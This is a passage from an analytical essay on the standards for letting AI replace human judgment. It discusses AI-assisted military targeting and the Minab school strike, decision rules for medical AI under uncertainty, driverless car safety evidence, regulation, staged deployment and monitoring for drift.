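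Changes in record-keeping could also matter. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the source of the records changed partway through the second period. The same page gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with fair reporting or US confirmation. The analysis has a minimum of 104 deaths in four years alone, so it must include incidents that the stricter total leaves out, or later additions to the records.

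The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, which is the biggest gap. The article compares two periods, not strikes with and without AI. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data don't show that Maven increased harm either, and the article acknowledges the other causes. A closer comparison would be between the nine months after the rule change and the period after Maven arrived, but it would include even fewer strikes.

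### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 182 people, most of them children. Just Security describes three impacts on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile hit. Fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war.

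The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. But in July, more than 120 days after the strike, the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026).

The reported cause is old intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall had separated the two for years, but US databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The question of how the building was used had a right answer, and that answer was available because the school had its own website.

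Accounts of AI's part in the mistake differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the compound was probably on a list people had built over decades and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, by contrast, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if it did, the school may not have been among them.

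*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's September report on an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review named three failures: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. This account makes AI one contributing cause, which is a weaker claim than the newsletter's headline makes. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

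CNN's sources gave a slightly different version. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the target-development platform contained alerts to re-check outdated intelligence, and people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since an alert that a file is old is different from a warning that the building is a school. Only the system's log would show what appeared on the screen and who dismissed it.

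On the public evidence, then, people, not AI, misidentified the school years earlier. AI may have contributed by letting staff process targets faster than they could check them, and by making them think that the software was checking. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If Central Command's one remaining civilian-protection specialist had spent seven ten-hour days reviewing 1,000 targets beforehand, they would have had about four minutes for each. According to Bloomberg, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

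Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a judgment about the process rather than a measurement of errors, but Minab makes it plausible. A person who approves a target using the same outdated file as the software adds no independent check.

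### How AI could reduce civilian harm

Minab is also the best argument for using more AI. Comparing new satellite images with old ones, or searching business listings for schools, is tedious work that software can repeat for every target every day. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. AI also wouldn't have to be very accurate to make fewer targeting errors than people, judging by what Khan and Gopal found at strike sites in Iraq.

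The case for using software is strongest when it can only question targets, not add them. Suppose a list of 2,000 targets wrongly includes ten schools and clinics, and human reviewers find six. Software then catches three of the other four but also queries 100 legitimate targets. If each query takes an analyst an hour, about 100 hours of work prevent three attacks on protected sites. The gain shrinks if the reviewers become less careful. If they find only two of the ten, and the software still catches three-quarters of the rest, two protected sites stay on the list instead of one.

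After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir promotes its software as a way to protect civilians, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes, and has added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. These checks are sensible, but no public results show how many mistaken targets they catch.

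### How speed and volume could increase it

An AI can make fewer mistakes per strike and still kill more civilians, because

total civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

If 1,000 strikes kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, the total is 400. If AI halves the average but the force makes 3,000 strikes, the total is 600. In Somalia, where strikes rose 2.4 times, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total deaths unchanged.

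An AI can make fewer errors than people on every kind of target and still make a campaign less accurate, because a faster process can add targets with weaker evidence. Suppose analysts have time for only 1,000 targets and choose those with the strongest evidence, of which 8% turn out to be wrong. They would be wrong on 25% of targets with weak evidence. An AI has error rates of 5% and 15% on the two groups, but it is fast enough to add 2,000 targets with weak evidence. The number of wrong targets rises from 80 to 350, and the error rate per strike rises from 8% to almost 12%.

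An out-of-date database entry can also spread an error to every system that relies on the database, and a faster system acts on more such entries before anyone notices. Lawfare argues that AI can magnify old sources of error and create new ones, but also that the US military already has the tools to use AI to reduce civilian harm.

Albergotti compares the debate with the one over driverless cars, which have fewer fatal accidents overall but attract attention when something goes wrong. Demand for travel largely determines how far people drive, although cheap taxis could add some traffic. The comparison leaves out the important difference that commanders choose how many strikes to carry out, and AI makes many more possible. US forces had hit about 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

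More strikes don't always mean more deaths overall, since they might shorten a war or replace a ground assault that would have killed more people. But a force that makes this argument has to estimate what would have happened without the extra strikes. Showing that its software is more accurate isn't enough. Errors per strike are the right measure for deciding whether software or people should assess a given target, but total harm matters more when deciding whether to introduce a system that will also change the number of strikes.

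There is currently much better evidence that AI increases the speed and volume of targeting than that it reduces errors per strike. This is a reason to demand proof from anyone who says that AI targeting protects civilians, but it doesn't prove that AI targeting has increased the death toll.

### What would let an outsider decide

An independent team could test the checkable tasks without firing anything. It would take old target lists, add sites it knew to be schools, clinics and homes, and remove any signs that they had been added. Analysts alone, software alone, and analysts with software would then review the lists in the time staff get in a real campaign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed sites from 10% to 5%, the team would need about 430 planted sites for each method. Repeating the test with 20 seconds, four minutes and an hour per target would show how much less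 accurate faster reviews are.

A live trial could test software that is used only to flag doubtful targets. The force would review every target in the usual way, then also run a random half through the software, so no target would get less scrutiny than it does now. Investigators with security clearance would judge whether each target the software stopped was a mistake.

For actual strikes, the force should keep a log that staff can't edit later, with these entries for each target:

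- whether a person or software first proposed it, and which version of the software
- the date of the newest image or report behind it
- every alert, and who dismissed it
- how long each reviewer had the file open
- the number of civilian deaths that planners expected

Each quarter, the force could publish enough for outsiders to judge without the raw log: the number of strikes with and without AI, broken down by target type and the rules in force, and an independent count of civilian deaths in each group. It should also publish how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected. If reviewers reject almost none, either the proposals are excellent or the reviews are a formality, and results from the planted sites would show which. With such figures for Somalia, Shabibi could have compared strikes from the same months under the same rules, though he would still have had to allow for commanders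 using Maven on harder or easier targets.

For Minab, releasing the investigation would help most. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for the complete, unredacted version in July. In another letter that month, senators asked how a school came to be on lists of verified targets. Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon prevents the remaining staff of its Civilian Protection Center from investigating major incidents such as this strike.

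No trial or log can show how many civilian deaths a military advantage justifies. A government can disclose its limits, such as the number of expected deaths above which a senior officer must approve a strike, and whether software applies them. Outsiders could then check whether its military kept to the limits, and argue about what the limits should be.

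## Setting the bar for replacing human judgment

An AI that makes fewer mistakes of one kind than people do usually makes more of another, and the organisation has to decide whether the reduction outweighs the increase. It should set the weight of each kind of mistake before it sees the results, because afterwards anyone with a stake in the answer can pick weights that favour the conclusion they want.

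### What a miss costs in false alarms

Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, and 1,000 of the patients have cancer.

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| AI | 100 | 540 | 640 |

The AI misses 50 fewer cancers but raises 90 more false alarms, or 1.8 for each miss it avoids. It is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting total errors would favour the radiologists, because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad.

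In military targeting, a false alarm can mean an attack on a civilian. A force that thinks a false alarm is at least as bad as a miss should reject an AI with the same figures.

The figure of 1.8 is also uncertain. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the radiologists', the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.8. That uncertainty matters to a hospital that considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, but not to one that considers it ten times as bad.

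Disputed labels can matter more than chance. Suppose pathologists disagree about whether 40 of the AI's 50 extra detections are overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the patient. If those 40 count as false alarms, the AI avoids only 10 misses and raises 130 more false alarms, so the break-even figure rises from 1.8 to 13. Even 13 may be too low, because a patient with a harmless cancer may have surgery, while a biopsy usually clears a healthy patient. If treating a harmless cancer is as bad as five false alarms, the break-even figure is 29.

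### Three rules for disputed labels

If the hospital decides that a miss is as bad as five false alarms, it can add up the harm on each side by counting each false alarm as one and each miss as five.

| If the 40 disputed cancers are | Harm with radiologists | Harm with AI | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,200 | 1,040 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 1,080 | −80 |

Manski (2024), an economist who studies medical decisions under uncertainty, recommends first discarding any option that is worse than another no matter what the truth is. This rules out neither the AI nor human judgment. He says no single method of choosing between the remaining options is optimal, though several are reasonable.

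One rule is to replace the radiologists only if the AI wins under every credible labelling. The AI loses by 80 if the disputed cancers are harmless, so the hospital keeps its radiologists. This rule protects patients from a bad replacement, but it lets one pessimistic panel block an AI that every other panel would accept. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a related result for a large class of problems in which the data may not reveal the better option. In all of them, a rule based only on the worst case keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, argues that worst-case rules in regulation are generally a terrible idea because they are likely to reduce well-being, but that they make sense in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

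Another rule is to replace the radiologists if the AI comes out ahead on average. If both labellings are equally likely, the AI is ahead by 40, so the hospital replaces them. It would do the same whenever the chance that the disputed cancers are dangerous is more than one in three. But somebody has to estimate that chance. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and a dispute that has divided pathologists for years may be one of these.

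The third rule uses *regret*, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. The regret is 80 if the hospital wrongly replaces the radiologists and 160 if it wrongly keeps them, so a hospital that wants to minimise its largest possible regret replaces them. The rule doesn't need probabilities, but it also ignores good ones. If the pathologists came to think there was only a 25% chance that the cancers were dangerous, the AI would be behind by 20 on average, and a hospital following the rule would still choose it.

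The regret rule can do better by dividing the work. If the AI reads a random two-thirds of the scans, the hospital's largest possible regret falls from 80 to about 53, whichever labelling is right. Manski shows that under standard assumptions this rule divides people between two options when neither is clearly better. A random division also produces a fair comparison of the two groups, but it may be hard to explain to patients, so Montiel Olea and colleagues work out which version of the rule randomises least often.

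### Harms that cannot be undone

The right rule depends largely on whether the hospital can reverse its decision. In one hypothetical case, the hospital will read 10,000 scans a year for ten years, and a study elsewhere will show after the first year whether the disputed cancers are dangerous.

If the hospital can bring the radiologists back, replacing them now would lead to a regret of at most 80, because the hospital would reverse a mistake after a year. Waiting for the study could lead to a regret of 160, so under the regret rule the hospital should replace them now. But if the radiologists would retire or lose their skills, a mistake would last all ten years and the regret would be 800, so the hospital should wait.

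Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The hospital could keep that option open by retaining some radiologists in practice, which would cut the largest possible loss from 800 to 80. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* similarly proposes that regulators allow partial marketing of a drug and change the share of patients who get it as evidence accumulates.

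For reversible changes, the average rule works well if the organisation has credible probabilities, and the regret rule is a reasonable substitute if it doesn't. Requiring the AI to do better than people under every credible labelling suits changes the organisation can't undo, and systems that could add grave harms people would not have caused. Software that chooses targets for attack is an example, especially because faster targeting can raise the total harm.

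How strict the rule should be depends on whether replacing people would bring harms that keeping them would not, and on how soon anyone would notice those harms and stop using the AI. A risk of death doesn't by itself justify the strictest rule, because a missed cancer can kill a patient whether a radiologist or the AI missed it.

### Who has to prove what

Organisations usually expect evidence that an AI system is good enough before it replaces human judgment, and they have good reasons. The developer holds the test data and profits from a sale, and people have a record of coping with unusual situations that a new system may not have encountered.

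But if every gap in the evidence counts against the AI, the people it would replace benefit from gaps in their own record. A hospital that has never measured its radiologists' misses can't know that they are the safe choice. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, published a similar complaint about driverless cars in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Its chief executive objects that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year.

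Some of the public's caution may come from overconfidence. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people require more safety from a driverless car than from a human driver. People also overrated their own driving, and those who thought themselves safest demanded the most from the car. But a sober driver has reason to ask for more than average safety, because the average includes drunk drivers.

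How sure the organisation needs to be that the AI is better should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Requiring 95% certainty makes sense if wrongly replacing people is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping them. In the hospital example it is half as bad, so a one-in-three chance was enough. It is fair for the developer to supply evidence about the AI and the organisation to supply evidence about its own staff, with both held to the same standard.

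### RAND's case against waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that a demand for near-perfect driverless cars would cost lives. They built a model of American road deaths and ran it for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
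| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average driver | Almost perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Most of the benefit comes from this improvement rather than from the 10% advantage at the start. If driverless cars covered 80% of miles, being 10% safer would prevent about 8% of deaths, while being 90% safer would prevent about 72%. The argument therefore relies on RAND's claim that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.

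In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) state that the user supplies the assumptions about how quickly cars will improve and how quickly people will adopt them, and that the model predicts neither. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but says that neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

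Waymo's record supports part of the argument. Its cars were far from perfect when they began carrying passengers, and a city that insisted on perfection would have missed the reduction in crashes. But the IIHS study found that reduction over only about 50 million driverless miles, which Americans drive about every eight minutes. Large safety gains evidently did not require widespread use, which weakens the case for introducing a car that is only 10% safer in order to improve it.

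RAND's threshold would also be very hard to check. An evaluator would need about 27 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet with 10% fewer fatal crashes was safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet would take more than 130 years to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. Kalra herself asked how anyone could know that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were widely used.

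### Trust, overstated gains and who bears the risk

Kalra also thought the right time to deploy self-driving cars was when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, and warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry. Cruise shows how this could happen. According to Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Cruise paid a settlement of roughly $10 million after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. California regulators also fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, so safety was not the only reason it lost trust.

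The backlash did not stop Waymo, which had 4,488 cars by November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In RAND's two scenarios, introducing the cars early would save more lives on average unless it carried about a 47% chance of a backlash that ended the technology for good, assuming that waiting carried no such risk. A permanent end seems much less likely than that. A delay of several years is more plausible, and would lead to fewer deaths than a permanent end.

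A more troubling reply is that the gains might not come from the driving software. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls this a *risk subsidy*. In its example, driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, but the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software is worse than a person driving the same car, so a buyer would be safer keeping the automatic braking and turning off the software. The problem is greatest for small advantages such as RAND's 10%, because differences between the cars could easily account for all of it.

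More traffic could also cancel a real safety gain. Zipper calculates that if driverless cars were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes. He adds that speed limiters, traffic cameras and safer street design reduce crashes without encouraging people to drive more. A city can adopt these measures and also allow driverless cars, but it shouldn't lower the bar for the cars on the basis of lives that cheaper measures would have saved anyway.

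The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also object to putting today's road users in more danger to make cars safer for future road users. That objection is strongest against releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. In RAND's early scenario, the cars start out 10% safer, so today's road users benefit on average, but pedestrians could still be worse off. An evaluator can check this only by reporting results for each group.

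### One flaw in every copy

A bad software update can affect patients at every hospital that installs it, while a careless radiologist endangers patients at only one. Suppose 100 hospitals like the one in the example use the same AI and together avoid 5,000 misses a year. If an update doubled the AI's misses, it would add more than 800 a month, enough to cancel a year's gain in six months.

A flaw can also persist after a recall. Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones had returned by November 2026. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country and filed another recall before it had a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these freeway incidents.

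AI has the advantage that a company can repair every copy at once, whereas nobody can correct all drunk drivers at once. In November, Waymo finished updating its cars' response to police hand signals after a single type of collision. But Claims Journal also reports a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, most of them after the company said it had deployed the remedy. Repairing a whole fleet at once is much less useful if nobody independent tests the repair.

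Shared flaws therefore justify requiring quick detection and a working alternative, but not rejecting an AI just because many organisations use it. In the hospital example, noticing the bad update within a month would preserve more than four-fifths of the year's gain.

### Errors that fall on one group

An AI can make fewer errors overall and still treat some people worse. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that few people would accept it, despite the drop in deaths.

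A less extreme version could easily happen in the hospital. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 cancer patients have dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see.

| | Misses among 200 with dense tissue | Misses among the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Radiologists for dense tissue, AI for the rest | 30 | 40 | 70 |

An AI might miss fewer cancers than radiologists overall but twice as many in a smaller group of patients. If the hospital has measured errors separately for each group, it can keep radiologists for the smaller group and use the AI for everyone else, which would miss fewer cancers than using either alone. It can't do this if it has measured only the total.

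Human errors are uneven as well, and organisations often fail to measure them. It would be unfair to reject an AI for a disparity smaller than the one in the errors of the staff it would replace. A single event is also weak evidence of a disparity. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes how a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in January 2026. The car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo's simulation suggested that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. An evaluator would need the rates at which Waymos and human drivers hit children near schools to tell which are more dangerous to them.

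Koopman proposes several minimum conditions for self-driving cars instead of one overall score. They include no more total harm than human drivers cause, no substantial increase in danger to any identifiable group, and no driving for which a person would lose their licence. A car must meet every condition, so a developer could not offset more pedestrian deaths with improved passenger safety. But a car that narrowly fails one condition could be rejected despite a very large gain on another, so whoever sets the conditions should estimate how much harm a delay would cause.

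### Somebody to answer for the decision

When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the patient can demand an explanation, and a regulator can stop the doctor from practising. Shame and the threat of losing a career don't apply to software. If the hospital blames the developer and the developer blames the hospital's data, the patient may get no explanation from anyone.

An organisation can fix much of this by naming the responsible party before it hands over the work. Koopman and Widen note that in 2017 a German ethics commission made manufacturers, rather than the people in the car, responsible for the safety of automated driving. Regulators can also impose heavier penalties on a company than on a person. California's ban took every Waymo car off the state's freeways at once, whereas suspending a person's licence removes only one driver.

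Human accountability often fails too. For example, the inspector general found no violation of the law in the Kabul drone strike. A named person who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day may be there mainly to take the blame. Accountability is a good reason to refuse a system if nobody accepts liability for it or nobody can inspect its records. It is a weaker reason to keep a less accurate person in the job, because most patients would rather avoid the mistake than have somebody to blame for it.

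### The right to a human decision

Some people object to a machine's decision even when it is more likely than a person's to be correct. A defendant may feel that a risk score judges them by what other people did. Manski (2020), in *Judicial and Clinical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, points out that courts typically don't accept the fact that similar people often commit a crime as grounds for convicting someone, although doctors routinely choose treatments based on what happened to similar patients.

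The difference is reasonable because a patient with a suspicious scan mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a conviction also blames the defendant for something they did. A statistical pattern can't justify that blame, however accurate it is. So the objection is strong for verdicts and punishments but weak for reading X-rays.

Bail decisions fall in between, since judges already predict what a defendant will do. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A right to have such a judge decide causes harm, some of which may fall on other defendants or victims of crime.

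Human decisions can also be hard to understand. A judge can give reasons, but those may not be what caused the decision, and the judge may be unaware of a bias. An evaluator can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes, but can't do this cleanly with a judge who remembers the case.

A human decision-maker can listen to someone who knows their file is wrong and look into it, even if the form has no field for the correction. An organisation can preserve this by letting people appeal an AI's decision to someone with the time and authority to change it. It should also measure how often these reviews correct a mistake and how often they introduce one. Where a decision affects only the person concerned, the organisation could publish the error rates of the AI and the human decision-makers and let that person choose who decides.

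## Meeting legal standards, replacing in stages and watching the result

An organisation that has set its own standard also has to meet the legal one, which may be quite different. Of the main rules that apply to medical software, driverless cars and autonomous weapons in late 2026, only the British rules for driverless cars specify what kind of human the AI has to match.

### Who has to prove what

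| Rules | Who has to show what | Human comparator | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for medical devices | The manufacturer shows that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale | None fixed | Tests on labelled cases, sometimes studies of doctors using the software |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The developer shows that the car can drive itself safely and legally | A careful and competent driver | Simulation, track and road tests, then yearly monitoring |
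| US federal vehicle law | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets equipment standards and recalls it if it has a safety defect | None | Crash reports and recall filings |
| California permits | The company shows that it is ready for each stage of testing and service | None fixed | Test driving, safety documents and incident data |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's sponsor shows senior officials that it works as intended under human judgment | None | Realistic tests |

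Many AI medical devices reach the US market because the manufacturer has shown "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, so the new device may have been compared with older software rather than with a doctor. If each version were allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original even though every version passed its comparison.

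Makers of software that marks medical images often have radiologists read the same cases with and without it. Those radiologists are rarely the buyer's own, so a hospital can't tell from FDA clearance whether the software makes fewer errors than its staff. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, covers evidence over a device's whole life, including whether people can use it properly, but it isn't binding. Some software that only advises doctors isn't legally a device, so the hospital's own test may be the only one. To be excluded, the software must meet several conditions, including that it doesn't analyse images and that doctors can check the reasons for its advice.

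The British system is not yet fully in operation. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, set out draft safety principles in June, and BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, reports that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027. The Act aims for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer than they would be without the cars. A fleet that met the first aim could still fail to make the roads safer if it added enough traffic.

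The draft describes careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. Any human data a developer uses for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A benchmark covering all drivers, like those in the American studies of Waymo, would not be enough.

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether they had met it. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than even the average driver. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to cover that distance.

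The government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That could be wrong if the software passes every behavioural test but occasionally makes a mistake that no careful person would make. The yearly monitoring would have to detect such mistakes after the cars were on the road.

In the United States, a driverless car that meets the ordinary equipment standards needs no federal approval before it drives on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, whether or not the car is safer overall than human drivers. States decide who may operate driverless cars, and California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering service to the public. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits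 to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one.

California tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to Sierra Daily News, the new rules include stricter criteria for showing that a car is ready, standards for remote staff and wider data reporting. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules regulate how the cars behave but don't require them to crash less often than human drivers.

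Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023, requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Their sponsors must test them under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and retest the software after changes. The directive exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

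The directive does not require a weapon to make fewer errors than soldiers do. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human action, so software like Maven, which suggests targets for people to approve, ordinarily needs no such review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions. The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

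### Replacing people in four stages

Legal approval rarely settles whether the AI makes fewer errors than the people it would replace, so the organisation needs to find out while it introduces the AI. It can hand over the work in stages and decide beforehand on the conditions for starting and ending each one.

| Stage | Evidence that opens it | Finding that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs silently beside people | It has passed tests on past cases with trustworthy labels | It does much worse on the organisation's own cases |
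| The AI advises people | In silent running it meets the bar, overall and for each important group | People with the AI do worse than people alone |
| The AI decides and a person reviews | In a trial, outcomes are no worse than under human decisions, and reviewers catch planted mistakes | Reviewers approve most planted mistakes, or serious harm rises |
| The AI works alone within set limits | Reviewers' changes no longer improve the results, and the AI recognises cases outside its limits | A serious error returns after a repair, or harm crosses a fixed limit |

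Silent running is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but it can't show how people will react to the AI, which the second stage measures. It also tends to favour the AI when doctors prevent the outcomes they predict, because their predictions then look wrong. The MASAI trial can't justify moving to the fourth stage, because a radiologist read every scan.

People may be least useful in the third stage, even though it sounds safest. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred decisions, a reviewer who checks 200 a day will see about two mistakes and may stop looking for them. Planting mistakes among the decisions shows whether reviewers have stopped looking. The planted mistakes need to resemble the AI's real ones, and staff need to remove them before anyone acts on them.

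To decide whether to drop the review, the organisation should check the decisions that reviewers changed. Suppose reviewers overturn 200 of 10,000 AI decisions, and an independent panel finds that they were right to do so 80 times and wrong 120 times. The review has added a net 40 errors, so removing it would make the results more accurate. The organisation might still keep it for any type of case where the reviewers were usually right.

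Each stage should apply only to the conditions in which the AI has performed well enough to reach it. A car that has driven well on city streets should have a human supervisor again when it first drives on freeways, and software that has read scans from one machine should run silently on scans from another. California's utilities regulator also reviews some expansions. In August it approved a request connected with Waymo's larger service area, nearly seven months after the company first filed it (CPUC, 2026).

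### Drift, updates and rules for stopping

A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a change in how staff enter data can make an AI perform worse even if its software stays the same. This is called *drift*. An inexpensive way to watch for it is to track the share of cases that the AI flags. If that share jumps from 14% to 20% in the week after a hospital installs a new scanner, a radiologist can read a random sample of the new scans to find out why.

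An update can also introduce a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links Waymo's trouble with school buses to software releases from 20 August to early November 2025. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

For medical AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer agree some updates with the agency in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes, how it will test them and what risks they could bring, and updates within that plan need no new application. This lets manufacturers repair software quickly, but a hospital should still run each new version on a private set of past cases. If the set contained 400 scans of confirmed cancers, the hospital could see within hours that an update had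 raised the AI's misses from 40 to 80, whereas cancers missed in current patients might take two years to appear.

Old cases won't reveal every problem, so the organisation also needs a rule for stopping based on real errors. It can't just run an ordinary significance test every month, because sooner or later one will raise a false alarm. One rule that allows for constant checking is to stop when

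2^*k* × e^(−μ) ≥ 100

where *k* is the number of misses since the last update and μ is the number expected at the acceptable rate. If misses happen independently and the AI is performing acceptably, the chance that this rule ever stops it is at most 1%.

At the hospital whose AI misses 100 cancers a year, or about 8 a month, the rule would stop the AI at 19 misses after one month, 31 after two or 43 after three. If an update doubled the misses, the rule would usually stop the AI within about two months of reliable counts.

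The count has to restart with each update, because a long safe record can hide a new fault. If the hospital carried over a year of good results, the rule would typically take about 11 months to detect the same doubling.

The organisation can list errors that suspend the AI after one or two occurrences, without waiting for a statistical threshold, such as driving into a closed work zone or proposing a school as a military target. It should also name who can stop the system, what work people will take back, and what evidence would justify restarting it. If the people who decide whether to pause the system would lose revenue from a pause, someone else should be able to order one.

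### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars entered construction zones the following spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

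The software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

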